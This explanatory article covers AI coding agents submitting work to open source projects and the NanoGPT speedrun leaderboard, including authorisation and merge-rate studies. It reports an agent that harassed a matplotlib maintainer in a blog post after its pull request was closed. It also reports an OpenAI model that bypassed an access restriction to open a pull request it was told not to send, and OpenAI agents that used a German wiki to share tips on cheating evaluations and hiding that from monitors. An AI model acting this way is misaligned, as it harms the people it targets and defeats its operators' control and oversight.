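# AI agents acting autonomously in open source projects and public leaderboards

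## How open source projects and public leaderboards take in outside work

Open source projects publish their source code under a licence that lets anyone read, run, change and share it. Many also let anyone propose changes, which a small group of maintainers can accept or refuse. Some public machine learning leaderboards similarly let anyone submit a result, and a few people decide whether it belongs in the ranking. For most of the history of both, submissions came from people and some simple scripts. Since 2025, coding agents, which are AI systems that plan software work and carry it out with tools over many steps, have also regularly submitted code and leaderboard entries, sometimes without anyone reading the work first. Disputes have followed over who authorised such work, who has to check it and who should get the credit.

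### From issue to merge

Someone who finds, for example, that a program crashes on dates before 1970 can open an issue in the project's tracker. Issues are public posts for reporting bugs, making requests or asking questions, and anyone with a free account on the hosting platform, usually GitHub, can open one. A maintainer reads the report, tries to reproduce the crash, and may label the issue or assign it to somebody.

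The person who writes the fix may be a stranger to the project. She copies its files, edits her copy and saves the edits as commits, which are recorded sets of changes, each with an author's name and a short message. Then she opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to the project's files that maintainers review and either accept or close. The pull request's page shows every line she added or removed, along with her explanation.

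Next, the platform's servers run the project's automated tests on the proposed version. These are scripts that build the program and run it on known cases. This takes almost none of the maintainers' time, but the tests cover only what somebody thought to test, and a change that nobody wants can still pass them all.

Review is the slow part of accepting a pull request. According to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts Kubernetes and many other infrastructure projects, every pull request, however it was produced, needs someone to read and understand the change, judge whether it is correct, consider security and long-term maintenance, and usually write comments or questions. More than one person should review it. The contributor replies and pushes further commits, and this repeats until a maintainer either merges the pull request, making it part of the project, or closes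 it.

Open source projects rarely pay for patches. Some people contribute or maintain as part of a job, often at a company that depends on the software or sells services around it, but many others do it unpaid in their spare time. A few receive grants. GitHub's *Welcome to Maintainer Month* mentions a security fund that has helped 67 projects in the AI software stack. Developers merged nearly 45 million pull requests a month in 2025, 23% more than the year before, but Abigail Cabunoc Mayes, writing for GitHub, notes that maintainers have no more hours than they had.

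### What a merged change leaves behind

Maintainers become responsible for the code they merge, so even a correct patch can create more work than it is worth to the project. If a library it depends on changes two years later and the fix stops working, the contributor may be long gone, and somebody else has to repair code they did not write. Eric Hodel, who maintains the Ruby package manager RubyGems, co-wrote an account of how this wears a project down. A useful program attracts developers who want to adapt it to their own needs. They send patches without fully understanding the implementation, maintainers merge them, and the codebase slowly becomes harder for anyone to follow. In this account, the cause is having many volunteers and no end date, not a lack of skill. GitHub has likewise said that AI made code easier to write but no easier to maintain.

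Contributing and reusing code also carry legal duties. Contributors usually keep the copyright in what they write and license it on the project's terms, so the project relies on them having the right to license it. Many projects ask contributors to confirm this in a short statement called a Developer Certificate of Origin. Anyone who reuses the code must then respect the licence. These duties can be light. *modded nanogpt remixed*, a small offshoot of the speedrun project described below, keeps the original's MIT licence, which mainly requires copies to carry the copyright notice. It also asks users to cite the original's nine authors, two of whom are listed only by online handles.

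Finally, the contributor gets a public record. The commit stays in the project's history under her name, and the platform shows it on her profile, where employers look. CNCF lists building a portfolio as a traditional reason for contributing, along with learning and giving something back. A public record gives people a reason to get changes merged whether or not the project needs them. The contributor gets part of the benefit, but other people have to check and maintain the changes.

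### Coding agents and older bots

A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it read and write files, search the code, build the program, run the tests and use version control. It plans, edits, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again. Earlier AI assistants only suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed.

*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), a dataset of more than 900,000 pull requests by five such agents, gives an example of how one fits into the chain above. GitHub's agent, Copilot, was assigned an issue, wrote a patch and opened a pull request with a detailed description. A human reviewer commented, and the agent replied and corrected the code in a follow-up commit. Copilot did all of the contributor's work in this exchange, but according to the paper, not every agent could respond to review comments at the time.

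An agent's operator is the person or organisation that runs it and gives it instructions. An agent needs an account to interact with a project, and the operator's choice of account affects what maintainers can see. Many agents run on the operator's own computer and use the operator's own login. Their pull requests appear under that person's name, so maintainers have somebody to ask but may not know that software wrote the change. Other agents use an account that the platform labels as a bot, so maintainers know they are dealing with software but may not know who runs it. An operator can also register a separate, ordinary-looking account for the agent, with a name and a picture, in which case maintainers may not know that it is an agent or who runs it.

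Automated contributors predate AI agents. Dependabot, which GitHub provides, checks the outside libraries that a project uses and opens a pull request when one of them has a newer version or a known security hole. Maintainers turn it on themselves, typically with a small settings file that sets how often it runs and what it checks, so they have agreed to its pull requests before the first one arrives. They can turn it off in the same place. Li and colleagues describe such bots as rule-based, meaning that a well-defined trigger starts them, they do one narrow job, and their messages follow a template.

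Even invited bots take up people's attention. Earlier research reviewed by Li and colleagues found that maintainers accepted bots' pull requests less often than people's and dealt with them more slowly, and that developers complained of noise and too many notifications. Coding agents lack the limits that kept this bearable. An agent acts on whatever its operator asks for, its changes can be any size, and the project may not have agreed to any of it. Maintainers also assign issues to agents in their own projects, though, and those agents have the project's permission, as Dependabot does.

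### A leaderboard that runs on pull requests

The NanoGPT speedrun is a contest to train a small language model as efficiently as possible. Keller Jordan, a machine learning researcher, started it, and it is hosted in the GitHub repository *Modded-NanoGPT*. On the original track, entrants try to train a model to a validation loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 processors. Validation loss measures how badly the model predicts text it did not train on, here a sample of web pages from the FineWeb collection. A loss of 3.28 means that predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) is, on average, about as uncertain as a choice among 27 equally likely ones, since e^3.28 ≈ 27. The target comes from AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the 2019 model GPT-2, which reached that loss after 45 minutes.

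In the third track, according to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), entrants try to get the model to 3.28 in the fewest training steps, however long each step takes. The model (124 million parameters), its architecture and the data stay fixed. Entrants may change only the optimizer and things close to it, such as the initial weights and the learning rate schedule.

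An optimizer is the rule that turns the gradient, the direction in which the weights should move to lower the loss, into a change in the weights. The common choice, AdamW, scales the step for each weight separately by the recent size of that weight's gradients. Muon, the track's reference optimizer, updates a whole matrix of weights together. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes an idealised version of Muon. This version factors the running average of the gradients as PΣQᵀ, where Σ holds the strengths of the different directions, then drops Σ and steps along PQᵀ, so that every direction in the update has equal strength.

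The reference version of Muon needs 3,500 steps and AdamW needs 5,625. These are the official track's baselines of 26 April 2026, as copied in *Leaderboard*, the results table of a separate workspace for AI agents. *Hybrid Momentum Methods for Optimizing Deep Learning Models* (2026), which tests a new optimizer on the track, equates 50 steps with 26.2 million tokens of text, or about 524,000 tokens a step. At that rate, Muon's 3,500 steps use about 1.8 billion tokens.

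To enter this track, a competitor opens a pull request with the training code and the logs of the runs. If a maintainer merges it, the result goes on the board as a record. A claimed record can stay in an open pull request for some time.

A statistical margin serves the purpose here that software tests serve in an ordinary project. Training involves random choices set by a number called the seed, so the same recipe ends at a slightly different loss when the seed changes. Someone could therefore rerun a useless change with new seeds until one run happened to reach a loss below 3.28. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) cites an estimate of this risk from 693 runs of unchanged code on a benchmark modelled on the speedrun. By that estimate, a check that used one seed and accepted any gain of at least 64 steps would have credited about one useless change in seven.

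An entry has to beat 3.28 by a clear margin, and the required margin shrinks with more runs because the error in an average falls with the square root of the number of runs. In the agents' workspace, a single run has to end below 3.275. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, a later and larger experiment on the same task, used eight runs with fixed seeds and required a mean below 3.27859, which the company describes as close to the official rule. The company estimates the chance of passing by luck alone at roughly one in a thousand, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.0013 between single runs.

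Real entries differ by less than that. In *Hybrid Momentum Methods for Optimizing Deep Learning Models*, the new optimizer averaged a loss of 3.27832 after 3,200 steps, while a tuned version of Muon averaged 3.27866 after 3,250. The claimed saving is 50 steps and the difference in loss is about 0.0003, and neither figure is usable without repeated runs. Results also depend on the details of the test. The leaderboard accepted a tuned baseline at 3,250 steps, but that baseline passed Prime Intellect's own check only at 3,290.

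The baseline has also moved. Wen and colleagues report a tuned Muon at 3,325 steps, and with the later figure of 3,250, tuning alone had cut 250 steps from the 3,500-step reference. A competitor who announces an improvement over 3,500 may therefore have found less than one who cuts 25 steps from the current record. According to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment*, that record stood at 3,225 when the company began its first experiment. By the time of the later one, an open pull request claimed 2,600.

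METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, points out in a note on the speedrun's two older tracks that the board's record leaves out failed ideas, so nobody can tell from it how many attempts a success took. A software project's history omits failed attempts in the same way.

### Effort and a person behind the work

Open source projects and public leaderboards both developed on the assumption that submitting work takes effort. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) describes how newcomers in the days of mailing lists had to subscribe, learn the local culture, format a patch correctly and argue for it. This didn't guarantee good patches, but it meant that most of them came from people who had engaged with the project. It also kept people out, as GitHub acknowledges, so making contribution easier has some benefits. Maintainers learned to look for signs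 of effort. Cabunoc Mayes writes that clean code and a confident handling of complexity used to suggest that someone had spent time understanding the codebase, but AI can now produce both in seconds.

Entering the speedrun mostly takes computing time. Prime Intellect's first experiment used about 14,000 processor-hours for some 10,000 runs, or 1.4 hours each, so the eight runs behind a solid entry take around eleven hours on one processor. That deters a casual prankster but hardly a company with idle machines, and Prime Intellect let two coding agents use its idle machines for two weeks. A leaderboard applies the same margin to careless and careful entries, a protection most software projects lack because their maintainers have no comparable number for judging whether a new feature is worth having.

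The other assumption is that a person is responsible for the work. A reviewer who asks why a function changed expects an answer from whoever decided to change it, and hopes that the same person will come back if it breaks. That person never needed to give a legal name, and two of the speedrun's authors are listed by handle. Projects had little reason to write any of this down while every contributor was either a human or a bot that the maintainers had installed. Jim Bugwadia, who founded Kyverno, a tool for enforcing rules on Kubernetes systems, summarized the expectation as "Own your commit" when his project had to write a policy on AI. CNCF explains that this means understanding the change, verifying that it is correct and taking responsibility for what it does.

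## When an agent acts on its own, and who authorised it

No one can be responsible for a commit unless someone decided to send it. When a coding agent does the work, a person may have read every line before it was sent, or nobody may have checked on the agent for days. People use "autonomous" to describe much of that range, so it is more useful to ask what a person had approved before the contribution reached the project.

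### What a person approved

An operator who wants an agent to fix a program that crashes on dates before 1970 can approve or reject each edit as the agent proposes it. Or she can let the agent edit and test freely, and review only the finished patch before deciding whether to open a pull request. Even if she reads the patch carelessly, a person has still decided that the project should receive the change.

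An autonomous contribution is one that an agent sends without a person approving that particular submission. For example, an operator might tell an agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and the agent then chooses the projects, writes the patches, opens the pull requests and answers the reviewers. The operator has approved only the general goal and doesn't see the edits or the submission. Sometimes the agent lacks even general approval because it acts against an instruction, such as when its operator tells it to send her the patch and it opens a pull request instead.

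Whether a contribution is autonomous doesn't depend on how long or how skilfully the agent worked. If an agent works alone for three days and then hands its patch to someone who reads it before sending it, the contribution is not autonomous. Dependabot's small version updates, which rarely start an argument, are autonomous because nobody approves them one at a time.

An operator who clicks "allow" two hundred times in an afternoon may also approve each step without understanding or approving the combined result. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar problem with safety controls that check one action at a time. During one task, an internal model built to work for very long periods noticed that other systems had successful private solutions and tried to obtain them. Each step could look acceptable by itself, but nobody would have approved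 the outcome.

### The operator's permission and the project's

An agent's operator decides what it may do with the operator's computers, accounts and unpublished work, while a project's maintainers decide what the project accepts, from whom, and how. Neither can give permission on the other's behalf. An operator cannot commit a project's volunteers to reviewing her agent's patches, and a company's agent needs the company's permission to publish its research, even in a contest open to all entries.

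Maintainers can switch on a bot or assign an issue to an agent. They can also publish a general invitation with conditions, usually in a contributing guide, or refuse some contributions in advance, as projects that ban AI-written code do. If the guide predates agents and does not mention them, it is harder to tell what the project allows.

A website's permissions don't establish whether anyone authorised an agent's action. On most public projects any account can open a pull request, and on an open wiki any visitor can change a page. Maintainers put up with that because a stricter setting would also keep out the people they hope to attract.

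### Pull request #31132

Matplotlib is the standard library for drawing charts in the Python programming language, with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, one of its volunteer maintainers, wrote four blog posts about an incident there in February 2026. The first, available as Longterm Wiki's copy of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, gives the background. Coding agents had brought a surge of poor contributions, and the maintainers had responded by requiring that all new code have a human behind it who could show that they understood it. The trouble had come from people pasting in AI output until the release of OpenClaw, about two weeks before the incident, made it easy to run an agent with very little supervision. OpenClaw lets a language model operate a computer and online accounts for days. A text file called SOUL.md describes the agent's personality, and both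 the operator and the agent can edit it.

An OpenClaw agent named MJ Rathbun, using the GitHub account crabby-rathbun, took up issue #31130, a proposal to speed up matplotlib by changing how it combines lists of numbers. *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), the agent's own log of the episode, describes the change. The existing function takes, for example, a list of x coordinates and a list of y coordinates and writes them into memory alternately, pair by pair. The replacement copies each list as a single block and then changes only the order in which the program reads the result, which is quicker. This is safe only when the lists have matching dimensions. The agent wrote a script to check that condition, changed the code in three files, and reported that the running time fell 36%, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. It then opened pull request #31132.

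Shambaugh closed it without a technical review, commenting that the issue was for human contributors. He explained why in the second *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* post. Besides the general rule about a human in the loop, he had written up this issue so that a beginner could learn how to contribute. He had found the possible speed-up himself, and he took longer to describe and benchmark it than he would have taken to make the change. He thought this effort was worthwhile to bring a new person into the project, but wasted on an agent.

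The agent responded by publishing an article of about 1,100 words on its blog, *Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story*, and linking to it from the closed pull request. It had gone through Shambaugh's record on the project and found that he had made the same kind of change himself, including a 25% speed-up that the project had merged. It presented the rejection of its own 36% speed-up as hypocrisy. According to Shambaugh, the article also described him as insecure and afraid of competition, used personal information from elsewhere on the internet, and stated invented details as fact. In its comment on the pull request, the agent told him, "Judge the code, not the coder" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The agent wrote in its log that it planned to watch how Shambaugh reacted, consider appealing to the other maintainers, and document future incidents to support a case for "AI contributor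 rights".

Shambaugh replied on the pull request that the agent could have asked for an explanation, and that a personal attack of this kind would normally lead to an immediate ban. He held whoever had deployed the agent responsible for its conduct. He also pointed out that the agent could have found the restriction beforehand in the issue comments or the contributing guide.

The agent's apology, *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned* (copy on Longterm Wiki), has the same date as the attack. In it, the agent admitted that it had crossed a line, accepted that maintainers have good reasons to set limits, and promised to do better at reading project policies before contributing. The attack stayed online, and the agent kept sending code to other projects.

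The maintainers later concluded that the speed-up was too fragile and too dependent on the machine to be worthwhile, so they would not have merged the change from anyone. By then people had read the article. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, generally when people had gone straight to its blog without reading his account or the full discussion. Ars Technica, a technology news site, covered the story using quotations that AI had made up and attributed to him, then withdrew the piece.

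### How much the operator steered the agent

The agent's operator eventually came forward anonymously. Shambaugh published the operator's statement in The Shamblog's fourth *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* post, subtitled *The Operator Came Forward*. The operator described a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent had instructions to find bugs in science-related projects, fix them, open pull requests and check for replies on a schedule. It also had to blog often so that the operator could follow its work without getting messages. It ran on a separate virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did.

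The operator's day-to-day messages to the agent were five to ten words long. When the agent mentioned a comment on one of its pull requests, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. The operator denied ordering the attack on Shambaugh or reading the article before it went up, and claimed to have responded to the complaints only by telling the agent to act more professionally. In one line of the statement, the operator literally admits telling the agent what to say, but probably left out a "not", because the lines on either side are denials. The operator left the agent running for six more days and did not explain why.

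If the statement is accurate, the operator approved a general goal and then let the agent say whatever it chose in public. The SOUL.md file did little to restrain it. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and told it not to stand down when it was right, to call things out and to champion free speech. Its only firm rules were not to be obnoxious and not to leak private information. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. It contained no instruction to attack anybody and none of the elaborate tricks people use to get round a model's safety training.

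Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the article without the operator instructing, reviewing or approving it. He puts the chance that the operator ordered it, or expected it and approved, at 20%, and the chance that a person was pretending to be an agent at 5%. Much of his evidence comes from the account's activity on GitHub, which he analysed in The Shamblog's third post, *Forensics and More Fallout*. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning, and the article appeared eight hours in. This makes it hard to believe that a person did the typing. It is much weaker evidence that no person ordered the article, since the operator could have done so with one short message that left no trace on GitHub.

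Other evidence bears more directly on whether the operator ordered the attack. The agent commented on GitHub that its operator gave it guidance about arguing with maintainers only after the incident. It attacked one person and then apologised, which does not fit an operator who wanted to stir up trouble. The operator's prose, which contains spelling errors, also looks nothing like the agent's. But the agent's comments about its operator were confused, and in places implied that it had deployed itself. The operator is anonymous and had good reason to play down their part. A copy of SOUL.md on the agent's blog mostly matches the one the operator supplied, but the operator could also post to that blog. Someone launched a cryptocurrency named after the agent within two hours of the story going viral, which suggests a possible motive for ordering the attack, though Shambaugh thinks unconnected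 opportunists are a more likely explanation.

Even if nobody ordered the article, it is unclear who made the agent so combative. The operator may have written the relevant lines of SOUL.md, or the agent may have added them while editing its own file. The operator claimed not to know when the lines about standing firm and free speech appeared. Shambaugh's best guess is that the operator wrote several lines, the agent changed some and added others, and the operator loosely supervised the result.

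Daniel Feenberg, commenting under Bruce Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026), objected that nobody can know the agent was autonomous without seeing the prompt. He is right that it can't be proved, because the public can see the agent's activity on GitHub but not the messages between it and its operator. Shambaugh thinks the answer matters less than people suppose, since easy, untraceable harassment is bad news whether or not a person directs it. The answer does affect how much blame the operator deserves, because ordering an attack is worse than failing to prevent one. Either way, the agent lacked the project's permission, because Matplotlib's maintainers had ruled out this kind of pull request, whoever was behind it.

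The agent also argued, in a GitHub comment, that an operator can do little to correct an agent beyond adding a note to its prompt, but the operator could have switched it off at any time. Shambaugh asked for it to be switched off, and the account was inactive by the time he published his fourth post.

### Pull request #287

OpenAI tested an internal general-purpose model as an agent on the fewest-steps track of the NanoGPT speedrun. The same model had earlier disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. The speedrun project invited pull requests, but OpenAI had told the agent not to send one.

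The model developed a method called PowerCool, which OpenAI describes as a power-law learning-rate cooldown. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step, and a cooldown lowers it towards the end of training so that the weights can settle. In a common version the rate falls in a straight line, so halfway through the cooldown it is at half its starting value. With a power law the rate can follow a curve instead. If it is proportional to the square of the time remaining, for example, it is down to a quarter at the halfway point. OpenAI says PowerCool led to a significant improvement but does not give the size of the improvement in steps.

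OpenAI had instructed the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The model instead followed the speedrun's own instructions, which call for a pull request on GitHub. It got past a restriction on outside access and opened pull request #287 on the public repository. Earlier models had given up on the pull request when they could not get through, so they may have complied more because they were blocked than because they were following OpenAI's instruction.

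The conflict between the two instructions was easy to resolve, because the speedrun's text explains to entrants how a result gets onto the board and has no authority over whether a company should release its results. OpenAI does not explain why the model put the speedrun's text first. It reports that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember helped, but it does not connect that finding to this pull request.

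After this and similar incidents, OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further, and added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it and alert the user. OpenAI then restored limited access. The pull request is public, but the evidence that the model was told to use only Slack comes from OpenAI. The company had little reason to invent this account, which makes its own controls look bad.

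OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but other entrants had already read it. Six successive record submissions cite it, at 3,030, 2,990, 2,930, 2,925, 2,900 and 2,890 steps. One of the six, pull request #300, came from Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model that Prime Intellect was running on the speedrun with full authorisation. Opus found OpenAI's pull request, used the discoveries in its own entry and credited them. The citations show that the idea spread, but not how much of the progress came from it. The step count fell by 140 between the first and last of these submissions, and at least some of that drop must come from what the later entrants added or tuned.

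OpenAI could withdraw its entry, but it could not make the idea private again. A closed pull request normally stays publicly readable, and even if this one had been deleted, people who had already tried PowerCool would still have known about it. For an operator with unpublished work, a single unauthorised submission can therefore be irreversible. Matplotlib's maintainers could at least keep the agent's code out of their project, although they could do nothing about the article.

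Which safeguards would have helped also depends on whose permission was missing. Crabby-rathbun's operator wanted it to open pull requests, so a monitor that checked whether the agent was obeying its operator would have had no grounds to stop #31132. A rule against AI contributions on the speedrun might have stopped OpenAI's model if the model had read and followed it, but the speedrun's maintainers had no reason to write one on OpenAI's behalf. A project can state what it accepts and an operator can control what its agent sends, but either can do this properly and still be harmed by the other's failure.

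### OpenAI's agents on a German wiki

An agent can lack both permissions. In 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing took over DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language wiki about programming, and used it as a message board. According to Willison, in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026), the agents were working on a web research benchmark with web access that was supposed to be controlled. They found they could edit public wikis and left thousands of messages for one another. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* dates the activity back to mid-May.

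Beatrice Nolan reported in Fortune (*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, 2026) that the agents made more than 15,000 edits over roughly two months, sharing tips on how to cheat in their evaluations and hide it from human monitors. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) gives a figure of roughly 17,000 posts, on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade.

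Anyone may edit DseWiki, but that hardly gives agents permission to fill a programming wiki with notes on cheating. The moderators removed any doubt in June, when they began deleting the pages. One agent then posted a workaround on a backup page for the others to find. Web access for a research task did not authorise this either, and OpenAI classed the incident as misalignment, meaning that the system failed to follow human intentions. About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, so the moderators could guess where the edits came from, but the names did not identify an operator they could complain to.

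Independent researchers reconstructed the incident from the wiki's edit history. They found that the activity stopped abruptly after people with links to OpenAI visited the site, and inferred that staff had noticed and shut the agents down. OpenAI publicly acknowledged the incident only after a news report, as Reuters recounts in *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). Days later, researchers counted at least a dozen more websites that the company's agents had reached, according to Nolan's *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (2026).

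OpenAI then published a framework for disclosing such incidents, along with six new cases, one of which resembles pull request #287. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents had been told to use only files on their own computers. When they could not reach one another's files, they uploaded the files to public websites. In both cases the operator had given a clear instruction, and the agents broke it to get on with the task.

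### Whether a useful result excuses a missing permission

The agent argued, against Shambaugh, that open source is about the quality of the code and that a faster program is faster whoever wrote it. Many readers agreed. The speedrun supports this argument better than matplotlib does. PowerCool worked, rivals built on it, and the contest moved faster than it would have if the model had obeyed. Other entrants could test the idea by running it, so they didn't need to trust the model or know who had authorised it. On this view, permission is meant to bring in good contributions and keep out bad ones, and it serves little purpose once a contribution has proved good.

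If good results excused uninvited submissions, maintainers would have to review every one to find out whether its results were good, which takes the very effort they are trying to ration. Pull request #31132 looked like a 36% gain, and the maintainers established only after further discussion that it was worth nothing to matplotlib.

Projects also decide for themselves what counts as useful. Shambaugh named speed as one goal among several, alongside review burden, trust and the health of the community. This issue existed mainly to teach a beginner, and even a perfect fix by an agent would have removed that opportunity. One reader of Shambaugh's post objected that, given what the maintainers later decided, they would have rejected a beginner's change too, and the beginner would have been just as annoyed. That is a fair criticism of the choice of issue. Another reader replied that a beginner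 could at least have learned from the feedback, which was why the issue had been reserved.

The speedrun is a harder case, because the result was good and the project welcomed pull requests. But the other entrants could have gained nearly as much if the work had been published with permission. Someone at OpenAI could have read the results on Slack and opened the same pull request the next day. By disobeying, the model either avoided that short delay or published something OpenAI would have preferred to keep private, and the decision to publish belonged to the company. Although OpenAI recorded that six submissions had drawn on the work, it described the episode as a failure and paused the model's use.

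People can still decide what to do with an agent's work by how good it is. The entrants who found PowerCool in public had no reason to ignore it, and they credited its source. Matplotlib's maintainers could likewise have made the change themselves if it had held up. But the quality of the work doesn't settle whether the agent should have sent it, which the operator has to decide before anyone knows how the result will turn out. The model showed the same persistence in getting PowerCool onto GitHub and in pursuing other systems' private solutions, and an operator who tolerates that persistence for its successes will get both kinds of behaviour.

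## What agents' pull requests contain and how often they are merged

The agent that attacked Shambaugh argued that maintainers should judge its code and ignore who wrote it. Several research groups have counted how often projects accept code from agents, mostly using pull requests from 2025. These counts are easy to misread because people arguing about AI in open source often treat four different descriptions of a pull request as equivalent.

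### Agent-authored, wrong, unwanted and slop

An agent-authored pull request is one in which a coding agent wrote most of the change, whether or not a person asked for it or read it. Such a change can be good. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes one that a developer made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It added tests to a project called dumbql, raising the share of code the tests run from 70% to 94%, and the project merged it.

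A pull request is wrong if the change doesn't do what it is supposed to do, or breaks something else. People also write wrong pull requests, and projects merge some of them. According to *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), 4.5% of merged agent pull requests needed a verified fix within 30 days, 1.62 times the rate for human ones, which puts the human rate at about 2.8%.

An unwanted pull request may work as described, but the project would rather not have it. The matplotlib speed-up would have been unwanted even if a beginner had written it correctly by hand.

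AI slop is low-value AI-generated material that its sender has not checked. Someone who has a chatbot reword a page of documentation and submits the result unread has sent slop, even though no coding agent was involved and the new wording may be accurate. Slop can also contain changes a project wants. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) found 12 cases in which maintainers labelled a pull request as slop but a newer pull request incorporated some or all of its changes.

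A single pull request can fit all four descriptions, and the worst ones do. Maintainers can test whether a change is wrong and decide for themselves whether they want it, but they usually have to guess whether an agent wrote it and how much the sender checked it.

### The AIDev dataset

Most of the published figures come from AIDev, a dataset that Li and colleagues collected from GitHub. Their paper describes 932,791 pull requests from five agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code). The pull requests span 116,211 repositories, an average of about eight per repository, and the data ends on 1 August 2025.

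Researchers mostly use a subset of the dataset, which contains 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars. GitHub users star projects to bookmark them, so the number of stars is a rough sign of public interest. For this subset, Li and colleagues also collected comments, reviews and the changed lines. The star requirement removes many personal experiments, but it also excludes more than 96% of the pull requests.

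The dataset has since grown to 7,685,281 pull requests from six agents in its fifth version, which runs to the end of March 2026, according to *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026). *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites GitHub's report that agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month by June 2026. Most of the merge rates below therefore come from a small, early sample of code written by models from 2025.

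Researchers find agents' work by searching for marks that each product leaves by default. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) lists the marks it used. Codex, Copilot and Cursor put their changes on branches (separate working copies of the code) whose names begin with "codex/", "copilot/" or "cursor/". Devin opens pull requests from its own bot account. Claude Code adds a line crediting Claude as co-author.

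Users can remove some of these marks, and some pull requests never carry them where researchers look. Hua sampled 1,219 merged pull requests whose commits named a Claude model. About 22% had no line about Claude in the pull request's description, so a search of descriptions would have missed them. Most of the others had only Claude Code's standard "Generated with Claude Code" line, and 1% named the model there. One group that studied rejected bug fixes excluded Codex because they could not establish from the "codex" label what the agent had contributed.

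These marks don't show which contributions were autonomous. A developer who reads every line before submitting can leave the same branch name as one who lets the agent submit overnight. The merge rates in these studies therefore combine, in unknown proportions, work that a person approved before submission and work that no one did. Agents like MJ Rathbun are missing from the original data because OpenClaw came out about half a year after the collection ended.

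### Merge rates by agent and by task

*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) examines the closed pull requests in AIDev from projects with at least 500 stars. The projects merged 6,774 of 11,048, or 61%. The share rises to 63% if the 1,249 that no human commented on are excluded.

Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, used different filters: they kept closed pull requests from projects with more than 100 stars and a permissive licence, and only those that someone other than the creator had reviewed or commented on. The projects had merged 69% of the remaining 7,156. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues studied only Python projects, with data up to November 2025, and found that 7,293 of 9,428 closed agent pull requests (77%) had been successful.

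| Agent | Peralta and colleagues: 500+ stars, human comment | Pinna and colleagues: 100+ stars, outside review or comment | Mazloomzadeh and colleagues: Python, 100+ stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 71.0% of 3,989 | 77.9% of 2,002 | 90.0% of 6,057 |
| Cursor | 71.4% of 788 | 74.5% of 569 | 53.8% of 541 |
| Claude Code | 61.0% of 213 | 71.9% of 139 | 75.8% of 219 |
| Copilot | 58.7% of 1,429 | 68.0% of 2,194 | 69.4% of 1,259 |
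| Devin | 53.6% of 3,380 | 61.6% of 2,252 | 37.8% of 1,355 |

Codex has a high merge rate in all three samples and Devin a low one, but the other agents' results vary more. Cursor, for example, ranks first in one sample and fourth in another. Codex accounts for almost two thirds of the pull requests in the Python sample, which raises that sample's overall merge rate. *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (2026) reports that 65.4% of Claude Code's 1,942 pull requests were merged, but it counts those still open as unmerged, which lowers the rate.

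Merge rates vary widely by kind of task. In Pinna and colleagues' sample, projects merged 84% of routine upkeep and 82% of documentation changes, but 66% of new features, 66% of bug fixes and 55% of performance improvements. Agents may be better at documentation, or reviewers may be less strict about it. Either way, an agent used mostly for documentation will look better than one used mostly for bug fixes. Bug fixes made up 42% of Copilot's pull requests, while new features made up more than half of Claude Code's. Merge rates also differ between agents on the same kind of task, with projects merging 83% of Codex's bug fixes and 46% of Devin's.

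### Agents' changes compared with people's

An agent's merge rate also depends on who uses it and which projects they submit to. Watanabe and colleagues reduced the effect of these differences by comparing pull requests from the same developers in the same projects. They matched 567 pull requests made with Claude Code between February and April 2025, in 157 projects, with 567 made without it. The projects merged 475 of the Claude Code pull requests (84%) and 516 of the others (91%). In both groups, merged pull requests typically took a little over an hour to merge.

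The two groups differed more in what they contained. Both had about the same share of bug fixes and new features, but 19% of the merged Claude Code pull requests added or changed tests, compared with 4.5% of the others. The Claude Code pull requests also had more documentation and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), and were three times as likely to combine several purposes. Their median length was 48 added lines and a 355-word description, compared with 24 lines and 56 words for the others.

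About 55% of the successful Claude Code pull requests needed no revision, close to the 59% for the others. Nearly half of the revisions developers made to Claude Code's work included bug fixes.

These developers had all sent other work to the same projects. The seven-point gap therefore shows what happened when people who knew a project used an early version of Claude Code there. It is weak evidence of how projects would receive unsolicited work from someone new.

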